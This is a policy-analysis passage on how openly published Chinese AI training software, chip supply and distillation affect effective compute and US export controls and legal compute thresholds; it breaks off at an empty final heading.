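Ant Group's first report on its Ling models, published in March 2025, focuses on training cost. The larger model, Ling-Plus, has 290 billion parameters, 28.8 billion of them active. Ant estimated that training it on a trillion tokens would cost 6.35 million yuan on high-performance chips and 5.08 million on lower-specification ones, a saving of 20%.

The saving comes from cheaper hardware, so it doesn't mean that Ant got more computing out of each chip. Even Ant's lower figure, about $700,000 per trillion tokens, is roughly twice DeepSeek's estimate of about $360,000 per trillion for pre-training V3, which has more active parameters. Some of the difference comes from the rental prices each company assumed.

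Ant moved training between several kinds of chip as they became available. Its engineers had to make basic operations give closely matching results on each kind, in both the forward and backward passes, because small differences can build up until the loss diverges. For clusters of mixed chips, Ant developed a method similar to DiLoCo in which groups synchronise after a set time instead of a set number of steps, so slow chips don't hold up fast ones. The report identifies the chips only by letters, so other companies can't tell which combination produced the saving.

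Ant later switched to FP8 training for Ling-1T, and published FP8 training code for a small model in the same series.

### What each laboratory has published

| Laboratory | Release | Date | Licence | Hardware | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Distributed Muon | February 2025 | MIT | Nvidia | Running code |
| Moonshot | MuonClip | July 2025 | – | Nvidia | Method described in a report |
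| ByteDance | Flux and Comet | 2024–2025 | Apache 2.0 | Nvidia | Running code |
| ByteDance | Triton-distributed | 2025 | MIT | Nvidia, AMD | Running code |
| ByteDance | verl | 2024 | Apache 2.0 | Nvidia, AMD, Ascend | Running code |
| Ant Group | Ling report on mixed chips | March 2025 | MIT (weights) | Several unnamed chips | Paper and weights |
| Ant Group | FP8 training code for Ling 2.0 | September 2025 | MIT | Nvidia | Running code |
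| Zhipu | slime | 2025 | Apache 2.0 | Nvidia, AMD | Running code |
| Alibaba | ROLL, for reinforcement learning | 2025 | Apache 2.0 | Mainly Nvidia | Running code |
| Tencent | Improvements to DeepEP | April 2025 | MIT | Nvidia | Code inside DeepSeek's library |
| StepFun | StepMesh, for serving models | July 2025 | Apache 2.0 | Mainly Nvidia | Running code |
| Xiaomi | Rollout Routing Replay | October 2025 | – | Any | Paper; others wrote code for it |
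| Beijing Academy of AI | FlagScale and FlagGems | Since 2023 | Apache 2.0 | Nvidia and several Chinese chips | Running code |

Most of this code is for Nvidia chips. The main exception is the Beijing Academy's software, which is designed to run the same training program on many Chinese accelerators.

The laboratories rarely publish the rest of the training system, such as the software that collects and filters training text, the schedulers that share a cluster among jobs and restart failed ones, or the full settings of their largest runs. For example, Moonshot released Moonlight's weights and optimiser, but not the model's training text.

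DeepSeek published V4's weights and many of its kernels, but engineers who wanted to train the model further had to rebuild most of its operations in Megatron, according to LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0*. They also froze several unstable parts of the model and forced some operations to give identical results every time, which reduced throughput by 10% to 15%.

### Who uses the code

LMSYS, the American research group behind SGLang, also provides some of the best evidence of reuse. On the day DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, SGLang could already run the model using DeepSeek's attention library, DeepEP and the fused MegaMoE kernel from DeepGEMM. Miles, a companion reinforcement learning framework that began as a copy of slime, could train the model. Miles's developers adapted kernels that the slime project had written for GLM-5 and used Xiaomi's Rollout Routing Replay, which sends each token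 during training to the same experts that handled it during generation.

LMSYS tested the combined code by training the smaller V4 on 32 Nvidia GB300s. The test ran code from at least three Chinese laboratories on chips that none of them could legally buy in China.

Nvidia has adopted Chinese work too. Its Megatron Core software can use DeepEP for traffic between experts, and its version of Muon uses a scaling rule that Khona and colleagues credit to Moonshot. They released their optimisers as open code, so any Megatron user can try them. The Amsterdam-based cloud provider Nebius used DeepEP in its training tests on B200s.

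Laboratories also improve each other's code. *Motif 3* (2026), from a South Korean company, adopts QK-Clip but replaces Moonshot's way of distributing Muon, in which every chip that holds part of a matrix repeats the same calculation. Motif instead gives each matrix to one chip. Tencent's changes made DeepEP up to 30% faster, and DeepSeek added them to the public version.

An American researcher published Muon, and Moonshot made it work at scale. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and GLM-5, as well as DeepSeek-V4, among the models that adopted it. Nvidia then built it into software for its newest chips. A Chinese laboratory that publishes a general efficiency improvement like this can expect American companies to have it within months, and sometimes on the same day.

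## How much effective compute the software adds

The published techniques save time in different parts of a training run, and some of their savings overlap. To compare them, it helps to convert everything into effective compute:

- training compute = chips × peak speed × MFU × training time
- effective compute = training compute × algorithmic gain

The algorithmic gain is the FLOP the old method needs to reach a given quality, divided by the FLOP the new method needs. The baseline in this estimate is a model with V3's design, trained in BF16 with the AdamW optimiser on software that overlaps at most half of the communication with computation.

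### Three clusters of 10,000 chips

At V3's measured MFU of 39% of the BF16 peak, 10,000 H800s running for 100 days would do about nine times the work of V3's pre-training:

10,000 × 989 TFLOP/s × 39% × 8.64 million seconds = 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The table repeats this calculation for three chips, with and without the published techniques.

| | H800 | H20 | Ascend 910C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful speed without the techniques (TFLOP/s per chip) | 170–215 | 50–60 | 90–140 |
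| Useful speed with them | 300–385 | 75–95 | 225–255 |
| 100-day total without them (10²⁵ FLOP) | 1.5–1.9 | 0.4–0.5 | 0.8–1.2 |
| 100-day total with them (10²⁵ FLOP) | 2.6–3.3 | 0.6–0.8 | 1.9–2.2 |
| Speed-up | 1.4–2.3 | 1.3–1.9 | 1.6–2.9 |
| Gain in effective compute, including Muon | 1.5–2.7 | 1.4–2.3 | 1.7–3.5 |

DeepSeek itself measured 385 TFLOP/s on the H800. A laboratory that hid its communication as well as DeepSeek but gained nothing from FP8 would reach about 300 TFLOP/s. The H800 figures without the techniques assume BF16 arithmetic with either none or half of the communication hidden.

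The H20 figures are the least certain because they come from the chip's specifications, not a measured run. The H20 should reach about a fifth of the H800's 300 TFLOP/s in BF16. Arithmetic takes so long on this chip that communication matters little, so most of the gain comes from FP8. In the table, FP8 is assumed to make training 1.25 to 1.6 times as fast.

The 910C figures multiply the chip's 16-bit peak by two sets of measured MFUs. Huawei raised MFU from 18.9% to 30.0% on Pangu Ultra MoE, and the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute raised it from 11.67% to 34.22% on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Pangu may have run on an older Ascend chip, so the table assumes that its MFU carries over to the 910C.

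The last row adds a factor of 1.1 to 1.2 for the Muon optimiser. A well-tuned 910C cluster does slightly more useful work than an H800 cluster of the same size with poor software. No published technique brings the H20 close to either.

The table counts only productive days. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, assumes that large Ascend clusters make progress 40% to 75% of the time and lose the rest to failures and restarts. At those rates, 100 productive days would take 133 to 250 calendar days.

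### Why published speed-ups don't multiply

Multiplying the favourable estimates for FP8 (1.28), hidden communication (2.0) and Muon (1.9) gives a gain of 4.9 on an H800, compared with 2.7 in the estimate above. Most of the difference comes from Muon, for which later tests found a much smaller gain than Moonshot did. The estimate above is also lower because FP8 and hidden communication save some of the same time. In this table, one unit is the time V3's chips spent computing in each step.

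| | Computation | Visible communication | Step time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16, no overlap | 1.28 | 1.00 | 2.28 |
| FP8, no overlap | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| BF16, full overlap | 1.28 | 0 | 1.28 |
| FP8, full overlap | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

FP8 makes training 1.28 times as fast as BF16 if the software already hides communication behind computation, but only 1.14 times as fast if it doesn't. Hiding communication makes training 2.0 times as fast in FP8 and 1.78 times as fast in BF16. Multiplying the larger figure for each technique gives 2.56, but the two together make training only 2.28 times as fast.

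Published speed-ups also have different baselines. The Shenzhen institute reported a speed-up of 2.93 times and Huawei one of 1.59 times, but they finished at similar MFUs because the institute started from slower software. A laboratory that had already fixed half of that software's inefficiencies would gain much less from the same code.

### What changes the gap with rivals

A company with unrestricted chips can use most of this code too, so the next table compares each restricted chip with an H100. In the H800 and H20 comparisons, the H100 also gets the new software. In the 910C comparison, the H100 runs well-tuned software from the start, because efficient kernels for Nvidia's chips already exist.

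| | H800 | H20 | Ascend 910C |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100's lead per chip before | 1.1 | 5 | 2.7–4.4 |
| H100's lead per chip after | 1.0 | 4 | 1.5–1.7 |
| Recovered performance | About 1.1 | About 1.2 | 1.6–2.9 |
| General gain | 1.4–2.5 | 1.1–1.9 | 1.1–1.2 |

Suppose a rival has ten H100s for every restricted chip. Against H800s, the software reduces the rival's lead from 11-fold to 10-fold, and no further improvement of this kind can reduce it below 10. Against 910Cs, the lead falls from between 27- and 44-fold to between 15- and 17-fold. The software therefore most improves the relative position of companies that use Huawei's chips, because so much of those chips' performance was missing at the start.

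These ratios favour the restricted side somewhat, since its rivals increasingly use Blackwell chips, which can also train in FP4.

### When the absolute amount matters

The distinction between recovered performance and general gains matters little if the concern is one dangerous capability that any developer might reach. Suppose a model needs 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute to acquire it. The cluster of 10,000 H800s would take 270 to 340 days with the baseline software and 125 to 175 days with the published techniques. The techniques would let the cluster's operator reach the capability months earlier, even if every American laboratory had doubled its output in the meantime.

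Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two effects of a rise in efficiency:

- The access effect lowers the investment needed for a given level of performance, so more developers can reach it.
- The performance effect raises what each developer can achieve with a given investment, including those already in the lead.

Their model links money to performance in two steps. Hardware prices determine how many operations an investment buys, and algorithms turn those operations into performance. Export controls make operations more expensive for Chinese companies. Better algorithms produce more performance from the same number of operations for everyone who can use them, and code that raises MFU lets each chip do more useful computation.

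They illustrate the result with a large investor, a medium-sized company and an individual, none of whom can at first train a model with a certain capability. As efficiency improves, the large investor becomes able to train one first, then the company, and finally the individual. By then, the large investor has moved on to more capable models. The same improvement in efficiency spreads the older capability and preserves the large investor's lead.

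The paper also gives reasons why the lead might shrink or grow. If performance on a task has a ceiling, as it does in recognising handwritten digits, the leader stops gaining and others catch up. In zero-sum competition, such as algorithmic trading, even a small lead can be worth a lot. Leaders also tend to increase their spending faster than others and keep their best methods secret, which widens the gap.

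Most of the code shared in this field goes from Chinese laboratories to American ones, which can combine what DeepSeek and Moonshot publish with methods they keep secret. Chinese laboratories have only the published work. Publication may therefore improve the American laboratories' relative position, even though it reduces the compute needed to reach any given capability.

Pilz and colleagues emphasise the delay between the first developer to reach a dangerous capability and the rest. A company that discovers a cyberattack capability early could use its model to find and repair vulnerabilities before others can exploit them. This works less well where attack is easier than defence, which they think may be true of biotechnology. More efficient software leaves less time to prepare.

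### Buying more chips

Using more chips can easily outweigh all of these gains. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes a planned data centre with at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs. Their combined peak 8-bit speed would equal that of about 81,000 H100s, or about 40 times that of the cluster that trained DeepSeek's V3.

Mint's *China's Nvidia alternative?*, which relays a Bloomberg report, says DeepSeek wants these chips to run its models and did not plan to train on them. The later reports that DeepSeek will train V5 on Ascend suggest that the plan has changed or that the sources disagree.

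If the whole cluster trained a model and each chip did 200 TFLOP/s of useful work (20% of its FP8 peak), it would complete 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day.

| Training compute | Example | Time on 160,000 Ascend 950DTs |
|---|---|---|
| 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, by the rule of six | 3.5 days |
| 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | GPT-5 (speculative estimate) | 24 days |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Grok 4 (speculative estimate) | 6 months |

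The estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 come from Epoch AI. All three times are lower limits, and the one for V4-Pro is unrealistic because a model that size can't keep so many chips busy. Even with V4's largest batch, 94 million tokens, a training step would last less than a second, and the chips would also have to combine their corrections in that time.

DeepSeek also has to get the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, but only about 320,000 of them will be 950DTs, and DeepSeek would need half of those. According to Mint, filling the order could take more than a year. Data center construction can also be slow. Satellite images in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) show another site, where Huawei is constructing a building for 100,000 Ascend 950s. Epoch AI expects it to open in early 2028 with about 76% of its racks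 in use.

The network is another limit. Huawei's largest supernode joins 8,192 of these chips, so the cluster would need about 20 supernodes, connected by slower links. Epoch AI points out that even within one supernode, the advertised speed is the rate at which a chip can send data into the network. Chips at opposite ends may get much less because they share links with other chips.

Poor reliability could reduce effective compute even more. If the cluster made progress only 40% to 75% of the time, the six-month run would take 8 to 15 months. Epoch AI also reports that DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips and couldn't complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site. Cunningham estimates that Nvidia's GB300 trains models eight to ten times as fast as a 950DT, a much larger difference than their peak speeds suggest. Nvidia's software reaches about 1,080 TFLOP/s on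 a GB300, so by that estimate the 950DT would reach 110 to 135 TFLOP/s instead of 200.

A final run is also only part of a training programme, a fifth or less by Cunningham's estimate. If a six-month run were a fifth of the total, the full programme would occupy the cluster for two and a half years.

### Meituan's 50,000 domestic chips

Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, may already have shown that a developer can make up for weak chips by using more of them. It says it trained LongCat 2.0, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Cunningham estimates the training compute at 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about three times V3's, and finds that such a cluster could have finished in around 33 days at an MFU of 30%.

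Meituan reports no rollbacks or unrecoverable failures, but it hasn't disclosed its MFU, how long the run took, or which chip it used. Because Meituan said each accelerator had less memory than an H800, Cunningham rules out the 910C, which has 128 gigabytes, and suggests something like the older 910B. But software can treat each half of a 910C as a separate device with 64 gigabytes, as the Shenzhen institute's software did. If Meituan counted that way, it may have used about 25,000 910Cs.

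Meituan's LongCat training run is much larger than Pangu Ultra MoE's. If Meituan's account is accurate, Chinese chips can already pre-train a model that needs as much compute as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In outside tests, LongCat performs close to Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, well below the leading models.

### How fast algorithms improve

Better kernels can provide only limited progress, because model FLOP utilization (MFU) cannot exceed 100%. Algorithmic progress, which lowers the number of FLOP a model needs, has no such obvious limit, and estimates of its speed vary widely.

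| Source | Rate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.8 times a year | Pre-training compute for a given prediction error |
| *The Price of Progress* (2025) | About 3 times a year | Cost of running open models, after removing cheaper hardware |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | About 4 times a year | His own guess |
| MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | About 60 times a year | Least training compute that has reached a given benchmark score |

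The Epoch AI figure comes from a halving time of 8 months, with a range of 5 to 14. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares the first three estimates and notes that they agree closely, though they don't all measure the same thing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many tests into one scale, finds higher rates than earlier work but describes its results as broadly consistent with that work.

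The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gets a much higher estimate because it measures how quickly later models catch up. A developer that catches up can copy published methods and train on the output of better models, so its compute savings come from much more than new algorithms. The estimate also depends on subjective weights for different levels of capability.

If algorithms improve threefold a year, the 1.4- to 2.3-fold speed-up on an H800 equals roughly four to nine months of algorithmic progress. The speed-up is mostly a one-time gain, whereas algorithmic progress continues.

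### How far behind Chinese and open models are

Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The gap has ranged from 4 to 14 months. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have been four months behind on average since January 2026, up from three in an earlier estimate.

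The real gap between open and closed models may be larger. *How far behind are open models?* finds that public benchmarks understate it by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

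These lags are short for such a large difference in compute. If the compute needed for a given capability fell only threefold a year, a developer with a tenth of its rival's compute would be about two years behind. At MIRI's rate, it would be seven months behind, which matches the average lag. But MIRI's calculation uses Epoch AI's compute estimates, so it partly restates the short lag instead of explaining it.

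Epoch AI gives Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, a score of 148.2, within the margin of error of the 150.0 it gives GPT-5, released the previous August. But Kimi's estimated training compute was about an eleventh of GPT-5's. Faster kernels can't explain this gap in compute, because they don't reduce the number of operations a model needs. Threefold annual progress would explain a factor of 1.7 over those months. Better data, model design, learning from other models and errors in the GPT-5 estimate would have to explain the remaining factor of nearly seven.

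### Rented, smuggled and stockpiled chips

Chinese laboratories may also have more computing power than the export rules were meant to allow. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about an eighth of the world's supply. An H100-equivalent is the peak 8-bit speed of one H100.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
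| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |

Renting and smuggling together roughly double the computing available to Chinese companies, which is about as much as good software does for an H800 cluster. But the estimates of renting and smuggling are also the least certain. One criminal case, over $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips, raised the estimate of chips smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

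ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs because of latency, the delay in sending data over long distances. This seems mistaken, because the chips in a foreign data centre exchange data with each other, and the distance to Beijing barely affects them. Chinese restrictions on sending data abroad and, since November 2026, the American limit on renting are more plausible obstacles.

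Some of China's domestic chip production relied on stockpiled foreign parts. According to Epoch AI, Chinese firms bought more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the December 2024 control, enough for 1 to 2 million Ascend chips, and Huawei's 910C also contained processor dies made in Taiwan. Epoch AI expects the HBM stockpile to run out in 2026 and estimates Huawei's output that year at 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. If Huawei had only Chinese-made HBM, Nvidia's output would be nearly 200 times as large as Huawei's.

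*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, uses a similar gap to argue for keeping the controls. It calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce until at least 2028.

V3 can be explained without any of these sources. Its 2,048 H800s were less than 2% of the roughly 116,000 that China bought legally, and DeepSeek's figures for them are consistent. The origin of the chips used for later models is less clear because laboratories have published less about where they trained those models.

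The developers' statements suggest that they are still short of computing power. In the leaked remarks to investors, Liang said DeepSeek had about 16,000 Huawei accelerators. Cunningham thinks that many could serve DeepSeek's users and do much of its post-training. Epoch AI reports that Tang Jie of Zhipu AI has said the gap between American and Chinese AI may be "actually widening".

### Learning from American models

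Distillation, or training a model on the output of a stronger one, is the best candidate to explain much of the remaining factor of seven. Epoch AI guesses that it can reduce the compute needed several-fold, and reports that Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models.

The evidence for that guess is thin. Olmo 3, an open American model, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its method. When DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's answers, the savings in pre-training compute were several-fold on a science test and far larger on a mathematics test. Distilled models may do well mainly on tasks that resemble their training data.

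Distillation needs little text. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax could have collected 100 billion from Claude. However, the student model can't be too small. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, while its distilled versions scored 62.1% with 32 billion parameters and 33.8% with 1.5 billion. Developers still need large-scale reinforcement learning to produce a strong reasoning model.

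Distillation mostly helps the developer that is behind, so it can narrow the gap in a way that a general efficiency gain, such as an open kernel, cannot. But it depends on access to the stronger model, which American companies could restrict. Epoch AI doubts that distillation closes a tenfold compute gap. It thinks the gap between the two countries is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, and could widen as American companies build much larger data centres.

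## What this means for controls based on compute

More efficient software weakens some controls on compute more than others, depending on what each control measures. American export rules limit how powerful exported chips may be and how much computing Chinese companies may rent abroad. Laws in the European Union, California and New York apply to models trained with more than a certain number of operations.

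### Limits on chips

A limit on one resource encourages developers to write software that needs less of it. After the 2022 rule led Nvidia to slow the H800's links to other chips, DeepSeek sent less data over them and overlapped the transfers with computation. Software helps much less against a limit on the number of chips.

Suppose an unrestricted cluster spends 50 days of a training run computing and another 50 waiting for data. The table shows the effect of a rule that halves either the speed of the links or the number of chips. The new software halves the traffic and sends the rest while the chips compute.

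| | No restriction | Links half as fast | Half as many chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old software | 50 + 50 = 100 days | 50 + 100 = 150 days | 100 + 100 = 200 days |
| New software | 50 days | 50 days | 100 days |

The new software removes the disadvantage of slow links. It also halves training time for a developer with half as many chips as an unrestricted rival, but the rival gets the same speedup and still finishes in half the developer's time.

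When export controls limit each chip's arithmetic speed, as BIS's have since 2023, software can recover less of the lost performance because pre-training needs a certain number of operations. But a buyer with enough money can compensate by buying more chips. BIS limited performance density to prevent this, though the H20 still met that limit.

The H200 policy limits quantity by capping shipments to China at half of what the maker ships to American customers. A cap like this works only if BIS can count the chips. Smuggling and Huawei's production add chips that the cap doesn't cover, and neither depends on better software.

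### Just under the limit on rented computing

The November 2026 rule also limits quantity. It requires a licence to supply chips to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP. National Law Review lists the H100 at 15,832 TPP, so up to 757 of them stay under the limit.

DeepSeek used 2.664 million GPU-hours to pre-train V3, which is equivalent to running 757 chips for 147 days. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took 2.95 times as many operations as V3 by the rule of six, so 757 H100s would need 433 days at the same speed per chip. Those H100s have about 61 terabytes of memory in total, more than twice what V4-Pro's weights, gradients and running averages would need at 16 bytes per parameter.

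The table also shows how long training would take in BF16 with no overlap between communication and computation. On H100s with V3's network, each run would take about 2.1 times as long. The compute figure for GPT-5 is Epoch AI's speculative estimate.

| Model | Training compute | With the published techniques | Without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 months | 10 months |
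| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 14 months | 2.5 years |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 8 years | 17 years |

The software therefore roughly doubles what a company can train within the limit. To cancel that gain, BIS would have to lower the limit to just under 6 million TPP. Even with the software, a company within the limit couldn't train a model on the scale of GPT-5 in any useful time. The company would also need chips for trial runs. If the final run used a fifth of all development computing, developing a model like V3 would occupy the cluster for two years.

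The AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export up to 26.9 million TPP a year to a single customer without a licence, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). WilmerHale calls this threshold "notably low".

The choice of chip matters too, because TPP is calculated from whichever number format gives the highest score. Nvidia's B300 has a TPP of 54,000, compared with 36,000 for the B200, because the B300 is faster at 4-bit arithmetic. The two chips are about equally fast in 8 bits. The limit allows 333 B200s or 222 B300s, so a laboratory that trains in 8 bits would do better with the B200s.

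Staying under 12 million TPP may not be enough to avoid a licence. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that, according to BIS, an older rule already applies if a Chinese company uses more than half of the computing in a data centre. A Chinese company that rents 757 H100s would therefore need a data centre with at least 1,514. Hiring a foreign company to do the training would not help, because the rule also applies when someone uses rented chips to train models for a Chinese company, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

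Renting from several unconnected data centres might work better. With methods such as DiLoCo, which synchronise sites only occasionally, five clusters of 757 H100s could in theory repeat V4-Pro's pre-training in about three months. This estimate ignores any loss of quality. But BIS might treat such sites as linked, and the company would have to keep every supplier within the rules.

Another gap, which National Law Review points out, is that the rule's text doesn't cover chips installed in data centres in the United States, because they have never been exported. Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that Chinese companies are already looking for ways to use American and European data centres through local companies with no obvious ties to China.

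### Training-compute thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer of such a model has extra duties, such as assessing the risks and reporting serious incidents. California's and New York's laws on frontier models set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP.

Faster kernels don't change where a model falls relative to these thresholds, which are based on the number of operations rather than the time they take. V3's pre-training needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP whether the chips worked at 20% or 39% of their peak. Better kernels may even bring more developers over a threshold by making each operation cheaper.

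Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because they reduce the number of operations needed for a given capability. If that number falls by a factor of three each year, a capability that first takes 10²⁶ FLOP will take 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two. Soon after, a developer could reach it without crossing the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

A model below the EU's compute threshold may already perform almost as well as one well above it. Epoch AI scores Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 almost level with GPT-5, and K2.5 took an estimated 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Compute estimates for the two models are uncertain, but they put K2.5 below the EU threshold and GPT-5 well above it. Neither model reaches the American states' threshold.

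The counting method can also determine whether a law applies. The rule of six gives V4-Pro a count of 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 3% below the EU threshold. Including attention raised V3's count by 13%, and a similar increase would put V4-Pro above the threshold.

Fixed thresholds therefore cover less of the dangerous capability over time, even if they cover more models as companies spend more on training. The European Commission can change its threshold, and it can also designate a model below it as a systemic risk. But lowering the threshold every year would bring more small developers and harmless models under the law. Lennart Heim, a researcher on computing policy, has argued that training compute works best as a first filter for deciding which models regulators should examine more closely.

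### Could the United States restrict the software?

The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, don't apply to published software. Software counts as published once it is "available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination" (eCFR, *§ 734.7 Published*). Posting it on a public website is enough, so DeepSeek's open kernels qualify. BIS also excludes information that results from fundamental research or appears in published patents.

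The two exceptions are certain encryption software and files that a machine can use to make a firearm. BIS could in principle add a third for training software, but the history of the encryption exception suggests that this would be challenged in court.

In 1996, the government moved encryption software from the list of munitions to the list of commercial goods, but did not give it the usual exemption for published code (Code of Federal Regulations, 2001). Anyone could export a printed book of encryption source code, but exporting the same code on a disk could require a licence. BIS's *§ 742.15 Encryption items* still explains that the government controls this software for its "functional capacity to encrypt information", not for any ideas it conveys.

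Two academics argued that these rules violated their freedom of speech:

- Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program as a graduate student at Berkeley and wanted to publish it. In 1999, a federal appeals court ruled that source code was speech and that the government couldn't require a licence before publication. The court then withdrew its ruling so that more judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed the rules before they did, so the ruling isn't a binding precedent.
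- Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. In 2000, another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but allowed the government to regulate what the code does. The government would have to show that the harm is real and that the restriction would directly reduce it.

Today, publicly available encryption source code is outside the regulations too. The only requirement is that publishers notify BIS if the code uses non-standard cryptography.

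A licence requirement for open kernels would probably face the same challenge. The government could again argue that it was regulating what the code does, but it would struggle to show that the restriction reduced any harm, because developers around the world have had DeepGEMM and DeepEP since early 2025 and engineers can rebuild much of the rest from published papers.

The United States can't stop a laboratory in Hangzhou from publishing code in China. A US restriction on publishing such code would mostly affect American contributions, such as Muon and Nvidia's Megatron Core. It could also discourage American companies from sharing improvements to the Chinese code they use.

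The November 2026 rule probably doesn't cover open kernels, although Morrison Foerster describes it as covering advanced chips and "associated software and technology, wherever located". The control applies only to items that are subject to the regulations, and published software isn't. Holland & Knight lists no change to that exclusion among the rule's significant changes. The software categories for these chips also mainly cover programs used to design and make them, and training kernels aren't used for either purpose.

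BIS has more power over code that companies keep private, such as an American laboratory's internal kernels. It has long treated making software available for download abroad as an export, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Letting a foreign customer run the software remotely has not counted as an export. Even the AI Diffusion Rule did not restrict published work, since its control on model weights applied only to closed models.

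### Spending efficiency gains on larger models

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in January 2025 that DeepSeek's success made export controls more important. In his view, more capable models are worth so much to companies that they spend any savings from efficiency on training larger ones, so the number of chips they can get still limits what they achieve. Heim has made the related argument that the companies with the most chips gain the most from better algorithms. He also thinks the controls take time to work, because developers keep using the chips they already have.

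Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories, so Amodei has a commercial interest in the controls. But DeepSeek has done what he predicted. V4-Pro has a more efficient design than V3 but took about three times as much compute, and the company reportedly wants a cluster of 160,000 Huawei chips.

Most customers may not need the most capable model. The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms push beyond Nvidia as DeepSeek turns to Huawei*, a New York Times report from May 2026, says Huawei and others are betting that a combination of chips, models and applications will be good enough for most uses. This could win customers for Chinese companies even if they never catch up at the frontier. This argument is less relevant to a control meant to delay military or other dangerous capabilities, which may depend on the best models.

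DeepSeek announced in April 2026 that V4 supports Huawei chips, but it reportedly still trained the model on Nvidia chips, so the announcement doesn't contradict Amodei's argument. Dan Kim, a former Commerce Department official now at the research firm TechInsights, says the controls have limited how many advanced chips China can make but have also pushed its companies to innovate.

### Building a Chinese alternative

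Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has long argued that the controls only speed up China's efforts to replace American chips. He expects the market to split, with Chinese models running on Chinese hardware and the United States losing influence over China's AI industry. Nvidia would profit from freer sales to China, but people without that financial interest make similar arguments. After V4's release, Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research in Beijing, said of the controls, "They are forcing China to build an alternative stack."

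The release of DeepSeek's Ascend kernels in September 2026 strengthened this argument. *DeepSeek and Huawei take aim at Nvidia's formidable moat*, an opinion piece in The Business Times, argues that free tools for Ascend could make it far easier for Chinese companies to stop using American hardware. The effect could also outlast the controls, because porting code takes a lot of work the first time, but once the kernels exist, a company can keep using Huawei's chips even if Nvidia's become available again.

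In its papers, DeepSeek also suggests hardware changes that would make chips run its models faster. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University describes these suggestions as an appeal to Huawei and other chipmakers.

China wanted to replace American chips before the controls began, and Huawei released its first Ascend chip for training in 2019. Relaxing the controls hasn't changed this goal, as Beijing's restrictions on the H200 showed. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University in Shanghai thinks Chinese officials may not want to interfere, as domestic chips improve, with efforts to reduce dependence on American technology.

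The Chinese alternative also needs enough chips. SMIC, which makes some of Huawei's processors, has struggled to produce them in large numbers, and their defect rate is higher than that of foreign rivals' chips. Open kernels make each chip more useful, but they don't help SMIC produce more of them.

DeepSeek's next model, V5, could provide better evidence. Hindustan Times reports that DeepSeek has already been training it on Ascend chips, but other outlets describe this only as a plan. People familiar with the work told Hindustan Times that success would show that Chinese chips can train a frontier model at large scale.

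### Better metrics and enforcement

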